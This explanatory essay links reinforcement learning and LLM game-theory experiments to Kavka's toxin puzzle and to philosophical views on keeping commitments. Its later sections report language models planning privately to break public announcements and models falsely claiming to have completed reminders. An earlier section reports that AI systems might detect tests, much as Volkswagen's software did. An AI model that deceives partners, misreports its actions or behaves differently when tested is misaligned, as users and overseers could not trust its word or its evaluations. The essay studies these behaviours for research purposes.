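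As in Death in Damascus, a learner that always takes the action it rates highest cannot follow a mixed rule, even if its estimates of the average payoffs are correct. Under the two-thirds rule the two actions are equally good, so the estimates give it no reason to continue two times in three. If it nearly always continues, exiting looks better, with a payoff of about 2 against 1 for continuing. If it nearly always exits, continuing looks better, with a payoff of about 4 against 0 for exiting. An ε-greedy learner that explores one time in ten earns 1.17 a trip while it favours continuing and 0.37 while it favours exiting.

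A softmax learner that averages whole returns does much better. At a temperature of 1 it would continue 58 per cent of the time and earn 1.31, and slow cooling could bring it closer to the best rate of two-thirds. REINFORCE also has the correct slope, $4 - 6p$, so a policy-gradient learner moves towards the best rule. In the toxin process the same estimator leaves out the payer's response to the agent's policy. The driver's policy, however, affects his payoff only through the turns he takes, and the estimator counts those at both junctions.

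### An agent that might be the copy

The toxin process becomes the driver's problem if the payer simulates the agent and the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real afternoon. Drinking corresponds to continuing. The payoffs are 0 for refusing in the simulation, 10 for drinking in the simulation and refusing in reality, and 9 for drinking both times, in place of the driver's 0, 4 and 1.

Suppose the agent always drinks. Then half the afternoons it experiences are simulated and half are real. If it drinks now, the day is worth 9 in either case. If it refuses now, the day is worth 0 in a simulation and 10 in reality, an average of 5. Drinking is better by 4, so it is no longer locally irrational. Seeing the money doesn't tell the agent which kind of afternoon it is in, because the simulated account shows the money too. A learner whose training included both kinds of afternoon, with the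 payment credited after the simulated drink, would learn to drink. If drinking reduced the day's value by 8, the two actions would be equally good when the agent drank 62.5 per cent of the time, and an always-greedy learner would again be unable to keep following the best rule.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that tests of AI systems in simulated environments also assume that the system can't tell a test from real use. A similar assumption failed in Volkswagen's emissions scandal, where software in some of its diesel cars detected the tests.

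### Learning with merged states

Engineers often make an agent treat different states alike on purpose. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) explains that a table of action values typically requires more data as the number of state-action pairs grows. *State aggregation* reduces the data needed by grouping many pairs together and using one estimate for the whole group.

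In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) study agents that see only which group, or *feature*, the current state belongs to. The agent follows a *reactive policy*, which depends only on the current feature. The policy assigns each feature an *option*, which in this paper means a fixed probability for each action, such as "continue two times in three". Options matter because a reactive policy that doesn't randomise can do arbitrarily worse than one that does.

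Their main example is a corridor of $k$ cells that all look the same to the agent. From the starting state, going left ends the episode with a reward of −1. Going right gives a reward of −1 for each cell entered and a reward of $k$ at the far end, for a total of 0, so the agent should always go right. Q-learning has trouble because it keeps a single entry for all the cells, although their values under the best policy range from 1 for the first to $k$ for the last.

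Take a corridor of ten cells, and let $f$ be the fraction of the agent's rightward steps that start from the last cell. The learner's value $v$ for always going right then satisfies

$$v = (1-f)(-1 + v) + 10f.$$

If the agent walks straight through, one rightward step in ten starts from the last cell, and $v = 1$, the true value at the entrance. An agent that picks a new action in every cell keeps turning back and repeating steps, which lowers $f$. When $f$ is 1/11, $v$ is 0, and entering the corridor looks no better than ending the episode. When $f$ is 1/20, $v$ is −9, and the agent wrongly avoids the corridor.

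Eberhard and colleagues show that the useful value for the corridor is the one at its entrance, because the agent needs it when deciding whether to enter. Using the average value of the corridor's cells, 5.5, would not solve the problem. If the left exit gave a reward of +1 instead of −1, that exit would be the better choice, but an agent that valued the corridor at 5.5 would still enter.

### Committed Q-learning

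Their algorithm, *Committed Q-learning*, changes one line of Q-learning. When the agent enters a feature, it draws an option and keeps it until the observed feature changes. An option can randomise, so the agent may still take different actions, but their probabilities stay fixed. In the corridor, an agent that has drawn "always right" walks to the end, and its estimate for that option approaches the entrance value.

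Eberhard and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 under three assumptions.

1. Every episode eventually ends, whatever reactive policy the agent follows.
2. During learning, the agent gives every option some chance in every feature.
3. The learning rate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy, so they add a condition called *rewire-robustness*. Rewiring an environment changes which of a feature's existing entrances each route leads to, but not the movements inside the feature. The environment is rewire-robust if any policy that is best after such a change is also best in the original. A corridor with a second entrance near its far end meets the condition, because going right is best whichever entrance the agent uses. Under this condition, the highest-rated options form the best reactive policy.

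Earlier guarantees required all states in a feature to have the same optimal action values, a stricter condition that excludes even the simple corridor. Some environments fail the new condition too. In one counterexample, the agent should enter a feature from one state but stay out of it from another. No single value for the feature works, because it would have to be above 0 for the first choice and below 0 for the second.

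The experiment in the main paper uses the corridor, with 1,000 runs at each of several lengths. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, while Committed Q-learning quickly found the best policy. This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but in an environment built to show it. The theorem assumes a fixed rule for exploring, whereas the agents explored less as training went on, from 10 per cent of the time to 1 per cent by step 1,000. Eberhard and colleagues leave open how well the method works when rewire-robustness holds only approximately, and how many options a learner needs.

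The absentminded driver problem meets the condition because the driver always enters the feature "a junction" at the first junction. If the options include continuing with probability 2/3, Committed Q-learning settles on that option and values it at 4/3. If the only options are always exiting and always continuing, it settles on always continuing, which it values at 1.

### What the learner is committed to

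Committed Q-learning uses commitment to collect consistent experience. The agent never chooses between keeping its option and dropping it, because the algorithm doesn't let it switch until the feature changes. This restriction doesn't make the final policy worse, since a reactive policy has to use the same option throughout a feature anyway. Kavka's person, by contrast, can see that the money has arrived and is free to refuse the toxin, with a reason to do so.

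In the toxin process, the agent's observation changes when the money arrives. Committed Q-learning would therefore draw a new option in the paid state, when the agent would need to keep the old one, and would learn to refuse to drink. An engineer could prevent this by merging the morning and the afternoon into one feature. The agent would then keep one option all day. If the payer read that option, the agent would learn to drink, as would a learner that rates whole policies. But the agent would drink only because it could not see that it had been paid, and Kavka's contract forbids this kind of forgetting.

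## Do agents learn to keep promises to one another?

Kavka's billionaire can read intentions with a scanner, but agents usually have to rely on what others say they will do. A promise is useful to the other side only if there is some reason to expect the agent to keep it. An outside mechanism can supply that reason by carrying out the promise itself or by penalizing a breach. Without one, the agent is still free to break its promise when the time comes. Reinforcement learners can learn to use enforcement, much as a Q-learner in the toxin process learns to bind itself at midnight. The evidence on unenforced promises comes mainly from experiments that tested language models without training them.

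### Learning to sign an agreement

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make agreements that the environment enforces. Each step of their *Markov commitment games* has three stages.

1. Each agent observes the current state and proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects them as a package.
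3. If every agent accepts, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If any agent rejects, they all choose their actions freely.

Each agent learns one policy for proposing, another for accepting, and a third for acting when there is no agreement. The simplest game is a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs for each agent.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −3 |
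| Agent defects | 0 | −2 |

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the partner does, so without an agreement both agents defect and get −2. If both have proposed to cooperate, accepting gives each of them −1, so both should accept. If one has proposed to defect and the other to cooperate, the cooperator would get −3 by accepting, so it should reject. An agent therefore can't gain by proposing to defect. Zhu and colleagues proved that proposing and accepting cooperation is an equilibrium of this game. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but it is worse for both agents.

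The agreement has to be conditional. If one agent simply bound itself to cooperate, its partner would defect and get 0.

### How the gradient passes through the partner's decision

The training method, *differentiable commitment learning*, is a form of policy gradient. When an agent adjusts its proposals, the update takes into account how they affect the other agents' decisions to accept. Write $\phi$ for the agent's proposal policy, $\eta$ for its parameters, $m$ for the set of proposals, and $\psi_j$ for the policy by which agent $j$ makes its decision $c_j$. The main part of the update multiplies the value of the step's outcome by

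$$\nabla_\eta \log \phi(m_i \mid s) + \sum_j \nabla_\eta \log \psi_j(c_j \mid s, m).$$

The first term is the usual one from REINFORCE. The second measures how changing the proposal would change the probability of each agent's decision. Another term covers cases where all agents but one have accepted, so the last agent's decision determines whether there is an agreement. This term compares the value of the proposed actions with the value of acting freely.

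A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, because it stays the same under small changes and then jumps, so Zhu and colleagues trained through a standard smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax distribution. In one version of the method, the agents have access to one another's policies during training, and in another, each agent learns to estimate them.

Whether an agent does better by proposing to cooperate or to defect depends on which packages its partner accepts. Suppose the partner always proposes to cooperate, our agent accepts every package, and both agents defect if there is no agreement. If the partner accepts with probability $u$ when our agent proposes to cooperate and $v$ when it proposes to defect, then proposing to cooperate is worth $-2 + u$ and proposing to defect is worth $-2 + 2v$. If the partner accepts half of all packages early in training, whatever our agent proposes,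 these values are −1.5 and −1, so proposing to defect is better. Once the partner has learned to reject bad packages, $u$ is near 1 and $v$ is near 0, so proposing to cooperate is better by almost 1.

The extra term resembles the one that REINFORCE leaves out in the toxin process, but it accounts for an effect that is easier to capture. The partner here responds after seeing a proposal, so an ordinary policy-gradient learner would in principle count that response too. In the toxin process, the payer responds to the policy before the agent has done anything.

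Zhu and colleagues also tried penalizing packages that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely would. The penalty helps agents find the better equilibrium, but it also discourages them from making proposals that would hurt others, so agents trained with it don't learn from self-interest alone.

### What the agents learned

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and accept it almost every time. They rejected deals in which only the partner would defect, so a partner that always proposed to defect could not exploit them. Zhu and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs and compared their method with three others.

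- Agents trained separately with PPO soon defected every time.
- Agents that could agree on payments to one another also ended up defecting, because they found no contract that both would accept.
- Agents with a mediator, trained to maximise the total reward, came second in one version and failed to settle in another.

In a second game, two agents start at opposite ends of a line and play for 16 steps. Each gains 1 for every cell it has advanced and loses 2 for every cell the other has advanced. Each agent always does better by advancing, but together they do best if both stay where they started. Agents with the commitment device gradually learned to stay, while those trained by the other methods did not.

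A third game is closer to Parfit's hitchhiker. At each step, one agent can take a loss of 1 that gives the other a gain of 2, and every other outcome gives both of them 0. No agreement about a single step benefits both, but taking turns would earn each an average of 0.5 per step. However, the agent that gains first would prefer not to take the loss when its turn comes. Zhu and colleagues solved this by letting agents sign agreements that cover several steps, and the agents learned to alternate.

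The method also worked with up to ten players in a game where each could contribute to a shared pool. With the penalty, the agents agreed on more than 99 per cent of packages.

These results show that self-interested learners can discover how to use a device that enforces agreements, but the comparisons don't show how much the special gradient contributes. The PPO agents in the prisoner's dilemma had no commitment device, so defecting was their only equilibrium. A fairer test would have given them the device but not the gradient.

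The agents did not learn to keep their word without the commitment device. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents stopped cooperating altogether under the policy they used when there was no agreement. The input to that policy is only the state of the game, not what the agents have agreed, so if the device failed just after both had accepted an agreement, they would fall back on this policy and defect.

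### Four mechanisms for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that self-interested agents could use to sustain cooperation. It tested six language models, each paired with every other, in four games. In its prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Without a mechanism, all six models defected throughout, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

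| Mechanism | How it works | Why a selfish player might cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same players meet for an unknown number of rounds | A partner can stop cooperating later |
| Reputation | Players meet new partners, who see their record | Later partners can refuse to cooperate |
| Mediation | Players may hand their choice to a mediator whose rule is public | The mediator can cooperate only if both players do so |
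| Contract | Players may agree on payments that depend on their actions | Defecting can cost more than it gains |

When agents interact repeatedly, the calculation is like the one for a payer that reads the agent's record. If a partner would never cooperate again after a defection, an agent does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, as long as the chance of another round is at least one half.

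Mediation can work even in a single round. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for any player who delegates alone. A player whose partner has delegated gets 2 by delegating too. If it defects without delegating, the mediator defects for the partner and the player gets 1.

A contract can change the payoffs directly. If a defector must give 2 to a partner who cooperated, a player gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever its partner does. Contracts could also help in another of the four games, which resembles Parfit's hitchhiker except that both players choose at the same time. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. Sharing gives each player 10, while keeping everything gives the second player 20 and the investor nothing. A contract that took more than 10 from the second player for keeping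 everything would make sharing that player's best choice.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support as an equilibrium any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. In practice, some mechanisms were much more effective than others. Contracts and mediation worked best among capable models, while cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners varied.

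The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. This pressure made cooperation considerably more frequent in games with the mechanisms, but not in the unmodified games. The models mostly explained their choices by self-interest and strategic reasoning. Because cooperating was often the most profitable choice, the results are evidence that the models understood the mechanisms, but not that they would keep a promise at a loss. In the terms used for Kavka's puzzle, a contract works like a fine, and delegating to a mediator like being tied to a mast.

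### Announcements in one-shot games

Two experiments removed the enforcement and looked at what models did after announcing an action. The first, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models in six games with groups of three to five players. Three games offered two options, such as ordering a cheap or an expensive dish when the group will split the bill. The other three asked for a number from 0 to 5, such as how many tokens to put into a shared pool. Each model saw everyone's announcements, including its own, then chose its real action in private. Each game lasted one round, and models faced no penalty for departing from what they had announced.

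The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, averaged over all models and games. Shi and colleagues sorted these departures by how they affected the model's own payoff and a measure of the group's welfare, assuming that everyone else did as announced. The last column below gives the percentage of cases in which a model made each kind of departure when it could.

| Kind of departure | Model's payoff | Group's welfare | How often models took the opportunity |
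|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

Many of the win-win departures would hardly count as betrayals. In the *weakest link* game, each player chooses an effort level and gets three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. Suppose a model has announced an effort of 5 and everyone else has announced 2. Keeping to 5 would give it a payoff of −4, while lowering its effort to 2 would give it 2. The lowest effort in the group is 2 either way, so the other players' payoffs don't change.

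The models' overall rates ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and most were between 54 and 68 per cent. The experiment's design explains much of this. Shi and colleagues paired each possible announcement by the model with each combination of announcements by the others. A model that ignored its own announcement would therefore depart from it half the time in games with two options and five-sixths of the time in games with six, for an average of 66.7 per cent over the six games. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7 per cent at all three group sizes, which is what we would expect if its own announcement had no effect on its choices.

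A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model honours its promises, either. Qwen3-30B always contributed to the shared pool exactly what it had announced. In the weakest link game, it also stuck to its announced effort in more than nine out of ten cases where a change would have helped it without hurting the group. So it may have been worse at finding profitable changes, or more inclined to repeat a number in its prompt.

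Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model departed from what it had announced. Most models usually showed little sign of noticing that they were breaking a promise. But the models were told to give only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed without mentioning it.

The experiment has two larger limitations as a test of commitment. First, the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had not promised anything, and the prompt told them to maximise their payout. Second, no other player could tell whether a model was disposed to keep its word. Unlike in the toxin process, nothing earlier depended on that disposition, so a selfish model would do best to ignore the announcement even if it could choose its whole policy beforehand.

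### Ten rounds with the same partners

In the second experiment, models made their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, each player first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do and what it would announce. The five players then made public announcements in turn before choosing their actions. Afterwards, each saw what the others had done and rated how much it trusted them.

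The table shows how often each model broke its announcement in groups containing only that model. The figures in brackets give the share of these breaches in which the model had already named a different action in its private plan from the one it announced.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 27% (98%) |
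| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49% (32%) | 99% (100%) | 37% (74%) |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% (54%) | 10% (28%) | 54% (89%) |
| Volunteering to prevent a disaster | 29% (4%) | 66% (87%) | 62% (44%) |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 88% (95%) | 20% (92%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 25% (75%) | 0% |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. In the three cases with the most breaches, the models had already planned almost all of them privately. Kavka's scanner detects intentions, and a private plan is closer to an intention than an announcement is. By this measure, the models never intended to do what they announced in these planned breaches. In the volunteering game, by contrast, GPT-5.2 usually announced its plan honestly and changed its action later.

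The plans are weaker evidence than a scan would be, because a model's written plan may not reflect what produces its choice. The prompt also had separate questions about what the model planned to do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Breaking an announcement sometimes left the whole group better off. In the restaurant game, each of five diners gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any single diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish. The Llama agents kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99 on average. The GPT agents broke their announcements about as often, but always ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.

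Models could also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. The Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game and only 6 per cent in the second. Their payoff stayed at about 2, so they had mostly stopped promising to order the cheap dish, rather than started ordering it. In the shared-pool game, GPT-5.2's breach rate fell from 97 per cent to 5 per cent, but by the end its agents earned about as much as they would have by contributing nothing.

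Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to keeping costly promises in the shared-pool game. Each token a player contributes returns 0.3 to that player, for a loss of 0.7. Over the ten rounds, the Claude agents' average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which corresponds to a contribution of about two tokens each. In the last round, they broke only 8 per cent of their announcements. But they always played with the same partners, and the prompts did not say when the game would end. Keeping a promise could therefore earn them more cooperation later, which would make it locally rational.

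In groups that mixed models, one model sometimes earned much less than the other. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents in the restaurant game earned an average of 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a disagreement about what announcements mean. Llama behaved as if others' announcements of the cheap dish were binding and ordered the cheap dish too, while the other models treated announcements as nonbinding. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. But two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents, and in most of the other games the differences were small.

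### A signal about the partner's disposition

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They gave the models a score for how similar their decisions were to their partner's. This score is something between a record of what an agent has done and Kavka's scanner, which shows what an agent is disposed to do. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

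Six of the nine models cooperated more as the score rose. They never cooperated at a score of 0 per cent, and each started cooperating every time at a score between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of its answers when the score was 80 per cent, then fell to zero as the score rose further. Each rate is based on only ten answers.

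Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a simple model. An agent that considers changing its action assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability $b$. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, an agent in a cooperating pair that switched to defecting would then expect

$$b \times 1 + (1-b) \times 3 = 3 - 2b,$$

which is less than the 2 it gets by cooperating if $b$ is above one half. With $b = 0$ this is ordinary game theory, and with $b = 1$ it is the reasoning of an agent facing an exact copy.

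The source of the score made little difference to how often the models cooperated, and Gemini and Claude responded to it even when it was random noise. Their cooperation also doesn't carry over to Kavka's puzzle, because being similar to the payer gives an agent no reason to drink the toxin once the payment has arrived.

Kimi K2.6 was one of the six models that cooperated at high scores, but it learned to defect when researchers trained it against a copy of itself. A model's behavior in tests can therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave after further training.

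### Promises that nobody could keep

Some promises fail because the agent has no way to keep them, not because it is tempted to break them. A chatbot without tools can't keep a promise to remind a user about something tomorrow, because it won't run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. They sent models 293 requests for things such as reminders, callbacks and notifications that a job had finished.

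Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were tested without tools and with a prompt that said nothing about their limits. They promised something impossible in 37.2 per cent of responses and falsely claimed to have already done something in another 8.7 per cent. This gave them a total failure rate of 45.9 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses and mostly explained what it could not do, but it also labelled all the responses, including its own. Human checks suggested that the judging system flagged too many responses. Tang and colleagues calculated that the smaller models' failure rate would still be at least 31.5 per cent if the judge had raised a false alarm in every such disagreement with the human checkers.

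Telling the smaller models plainly that they could not act between messages reduced their failures from 45.9 to 25 per cent. This made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. They still failed to call the tool for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. Instructing the models to call the tool or decline the request reduced failures further, but made them refuse some reminders they could have set. Having them rewrite replies that the checking system flagged worked better and led to fewer refusals.

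An impossible promise is not a commitment in Kavka's sense, because the agent is not free to keep it. Counting failures to keep such promises as broken promises would make a model look unfaithful when it had only misunderstood its situation. Scheduling a reminder is a modest form of precommitment, because the model acts when it makes the promise and the scheduler runs it again when the reminder is due.

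### What training would have to show

Shi and colleagues did not enforce promises, but they also did not train their models to keep or break them. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents, but the environment enforced the agreements. Neither study shows whether training can produce an agent that keeps its word when breaking it would benefit the agent.

Standard training would probably not teach an agent to keep its promises. Suppose the agent in the toxin process can promise each morning to drink. If the payer believed every promise, a learner would promise, take the 10 and refuse to drink. If the payer instead paid with a probability equal to the rate at which the agent's policy keeps its promises, that rate would be $d$, and the process would be the same as before. A Q-learner would again stop drinking, and its promises would become worthless.

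Earlier training results are consistent with this, although they do not involve promises of this kind. Piche and colleagues trained bargaining agents that became greedy, and Tewolde and colleagues cite work going back to 1996 in which agents that learned independently tended to learn to defect in one-shot dilemmas.

A direct test would need a partner that responds, before the agent acts, to how reliably the agent's policy keeps promises. The act would have to stay hidden from later partners so that the agent could not benefit from a good record. Researchers could train one group of agents with an ordinary policy gradient and another with an estimate that includes the partner's response. Based on the calculations for the toxin process, the first group should learn to break its promises and the second to keep them. Testing both groups in unfamiliar games with larger rewards for breaking a promise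 would show whether the second group had learned to keep promises in general or only to make the right move in one game.

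## Is a learned disposition to keep commitments rational, and does it last?

Suppose an agent has been trained to drink the toxin whenever it has the money. It gives up 1 every afternoon but earns 9 a day, while an agent that always refuses earns nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether a person with this disposition would be rational to act on it. They differ over whether to judge the act by its value at the moment of acting or by the value, in advance, of the policy behind it. The same two quantities distinguish the learners.

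### Gauthier's case for drinking

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that a rational person would drink the toxin. He starts with two farmers who would both gain by harvesting together. One farmer's crops ripen first, and his neighbour will help him only in return for help later. But the first farmer is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and once he has been helped, returning the help would only leave him worse off. If he judges each act by its future effects, he will not return the help. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and can tell that he won't, so they harvest alone and both do worse.

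Gauthier concludes that the farmer is mistaken about his reasons. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all the consequences of using it, including the options it opens up. A farmer whose way of deliberating lets him give sincere assurances gets help with his harvest. That way of deliberating is therefore rational, and so is returning the help, even though by then the farmer would be better off not returning it.

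Since some assurances are foolish, Gauthier adds a test for the moment of acting. The agent asks whether keeping the commitment will leave it at least as well off as if it had never committed itself. If so, it chooses only among acts that fit the commitment; otherwise, it does whatever is now best. A buyer who offered 100 dollars for something the seller would have sold for 50 should still pay if it is worth 100 to the buyer. But someone who promised to come to a trivial meeting, forgetting that they needed the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise.

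In the toxin process, an agent that drinks ends the day with 9, and without the commitment it would have ended with 0, so it passes the test. If the toxin were fifty times worse on one afternoon in twenty, drinking on those afternoons would leave the agent with −40, so it should refuse. A policy can include this exception. If the agent drinks only on ordinary afternoons, the payer reads a 0.95 probability of drinking and the agent earns about 8.6 a day, compared with 6.55 if it drank every time.

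Gauthier replies to readers who think drinking the toxin is mad. He argues that it would be rational to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if that secured the million. Deciding to drink would earn the same money without the night tied up. The argument is weakest in assuming that a person can decide this way. Kavka thought they couldn't, because they see no reason to drink. Gauthier answers that the reasons for forming an intention can also be reasons for carrying it out, which Kavka denies.

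The test also implies that a rational person would not carry out a failed threat, and so could not sincerely make it, because carrying it out normally leaves a person worse off than if they had made no threat. This consequence embarrassed Gauthier, who had earlier defended nuclear deterrence as rational and now withdrew that defence.

The test also causes problems when outcomes depend on chance. In one of his examples, a farmer who exchanges help with a neighbour has a 0.8 probability of ending up with 8 and otherwise gets 0. Working alone would give him 5. An unconditional promise to return help has an expected value of 6.4 for him, but if he is unlucky, keeping it would leave him with 0 instead of 5, so by the test he would break it. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 by working alone. Because this farmer would return the help only 80% of the time,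 the exchange is worth 8 to the neighbour, who declines. A learner that selected whole policies would keep the promise even when unlucky and average 6.4.

Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to policies. A farmer with a general policy of making such promises may be better off, even after an unlucky day, than if they had never had the policy, because its other gains may outweigh that day's loss. Gauthier still rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, because the loss from carrying one out would exceed any gain from the whole policy.

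### Parfit's objection

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like the drinker's, but denies that this makes it rational to act on the disposition. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the threat-ignorer hands over a coconut. By this point, the disposition has already saved the threat-ignorer's life, and a rescue party has just landed.

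Parfit was replying to a different essay by Gauthier, but the 1994 test seems to lead to the same result. The threat-ignorer has done better than if they had never acquired the disposition, so by that test they should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier could avoid this by holding that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it still benefits the agent. But Parfit points out that he could then no longer defend keeping a promise that one could break quickly and in secret. He could not defend drinking the toxin either, because by the afternoon the disposition to drink no longer benefits the agent. In both cases the agent already has the benefit and now faces the cost, so it is hard to find a principle on which the agent should drink the toxin but give up the coconut.

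In another, more extreme case from Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit finds it very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was rational merely because it resulted from a useful disposition.

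Gauthier's main objection to this kind of view is that it makes rationality self-defeating, since a rational person would have to get around their own rationality to win the million. Parfit accepts that irrationality sometimes benefits people. A demon could reward people for holding false beliefs, but the beliefs would still be false. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also rejects Gauthier's argument that if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it is rational to drink it.

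Parfit's view is difficult for a person to put into practice, because it is hard to become disposed to do something you believe is irrational. He suggests that it might take drugs or hypnosis. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't have this difficulty, since training can make it more likely to drink the toxin without changing any belief about whether drinking it is rational.

### Resolution and regret

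Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names him and Gauthier as the most prominent dissenters from Kavka's verdict. Mele criticises both in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) object to strong resolution, which keeps the agent to its original ranking of the options. They argue that it understates the agent's freedom at the time of acting and treats the agent more like a machine locked into a plan.

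Gauthier had another reason to reject this view, which he had once held. An agent that always deferred to its earlier judgement would carry out an apocalyptic threat even when it knew the threat had failed, provided that making the threat had looked like a good gamble at the start.

Michael Bratman takes a position between resolution and constant reconsideration. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he explains that people need plans because they have limited time to think and can coordinate with others only if they can predict their own actions. Plans serve these purposes only if they are fairly stable. But he doesn't think an agent should stick to a plan no matter what. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he calls that "policy worship" and holds that a clear present preference normally overrides an earlier policy.

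Bratman makes an exception for temptation. Suppose a person has a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner so they can work afterwards. When someone offers a second glass, they briefly prefer to drink it, just this once. But they know they would later regret it and would be glad to have refused. Bratman argues that this can make it rational to keep to the policy, because a person who plans ahead normally cares how they will see the matter later.

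Anticipated regret supports the one-glass policy but not drinking the toxin. By evening, a person who drank would regret a day of illness that earned them nothing, while a person who refused would have the same money and no regrets. Gauthier could object that Bratman's agent would foresee this at midnight and so never get the million. Other critics dispute which regret matters. *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman, 2017) argues that an intention stays stable because the agent aims to avoid regretting having trusted it in the first place.

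### Matching the views to learners

| Philosopher | What settles the matter in the afternoon | Drink? | Nearest learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | What can still follow from the act | No | One that learns action values |
| McClennen | The plan that was best at the start | Yes | One that selects whole policies |
| Gauthier | Whether the plan beats having made no commitment | Yes | One that selects policies with exceptions for disasters |
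| Bratman | Whether the agent would later regret dropping the plan | No | One that keeps its original discounting |

The last row refers to the time-consistent agent of Moghimi and colleagues, which waits for the larger, later reward but would still refuse the toxin. Its choices match Bratman's view in both cases, but for a different reason, since it evaluates rewards from the start of the episode and doesn't take regret into account. The second half of Parfit's view fits the engineer better than the learner. The engineer may have good reason to select a policy that drinks the toxin, even though drinking still has an action value of −1.

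The match is looser than the table suggests, because all four philosophers discuss people who deliberate. Gauthier tests whether an act fits the agent's earlier actions, such as giving an assurance, but in the toxin process the agent does nothing in the morning, and the payer reads its policy. A policy-gradient agent can also drink without comparing any options. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) describes a finished policy as static, meaning that the agent looks up an action for the current state and doesn't reflect on it.

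Ashton and Franklin nevertheless argue that such agents can have intentions. They consider *model-free* agents, which learn by trial and error without a model of how the world works. People often act intentionally out of habit, by recognising a familiar situation and repeating what they did before, and a trained policy works similarly. Ashton and Franklin compare this to "System 1", a popular name for fast, intuitive thinking, but they warn that many psychologists doubt the mind divides so neatly into two systems.

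Ashton and Franklin also cite a legal definition of intention that does not mention planning. On this definition, a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This is little help with the toxin, because drinking cannot bring about a payment that has already arrived. An agent could drink with the intention of being paid only if it falsely believed that drinking might bring about the payment. They also draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual act is intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. Nobody has shown that a reinforcement learner does this. The habit-like intention that Ashton and Franklin describe is therefore a disposition without the reasons that Kavka required.

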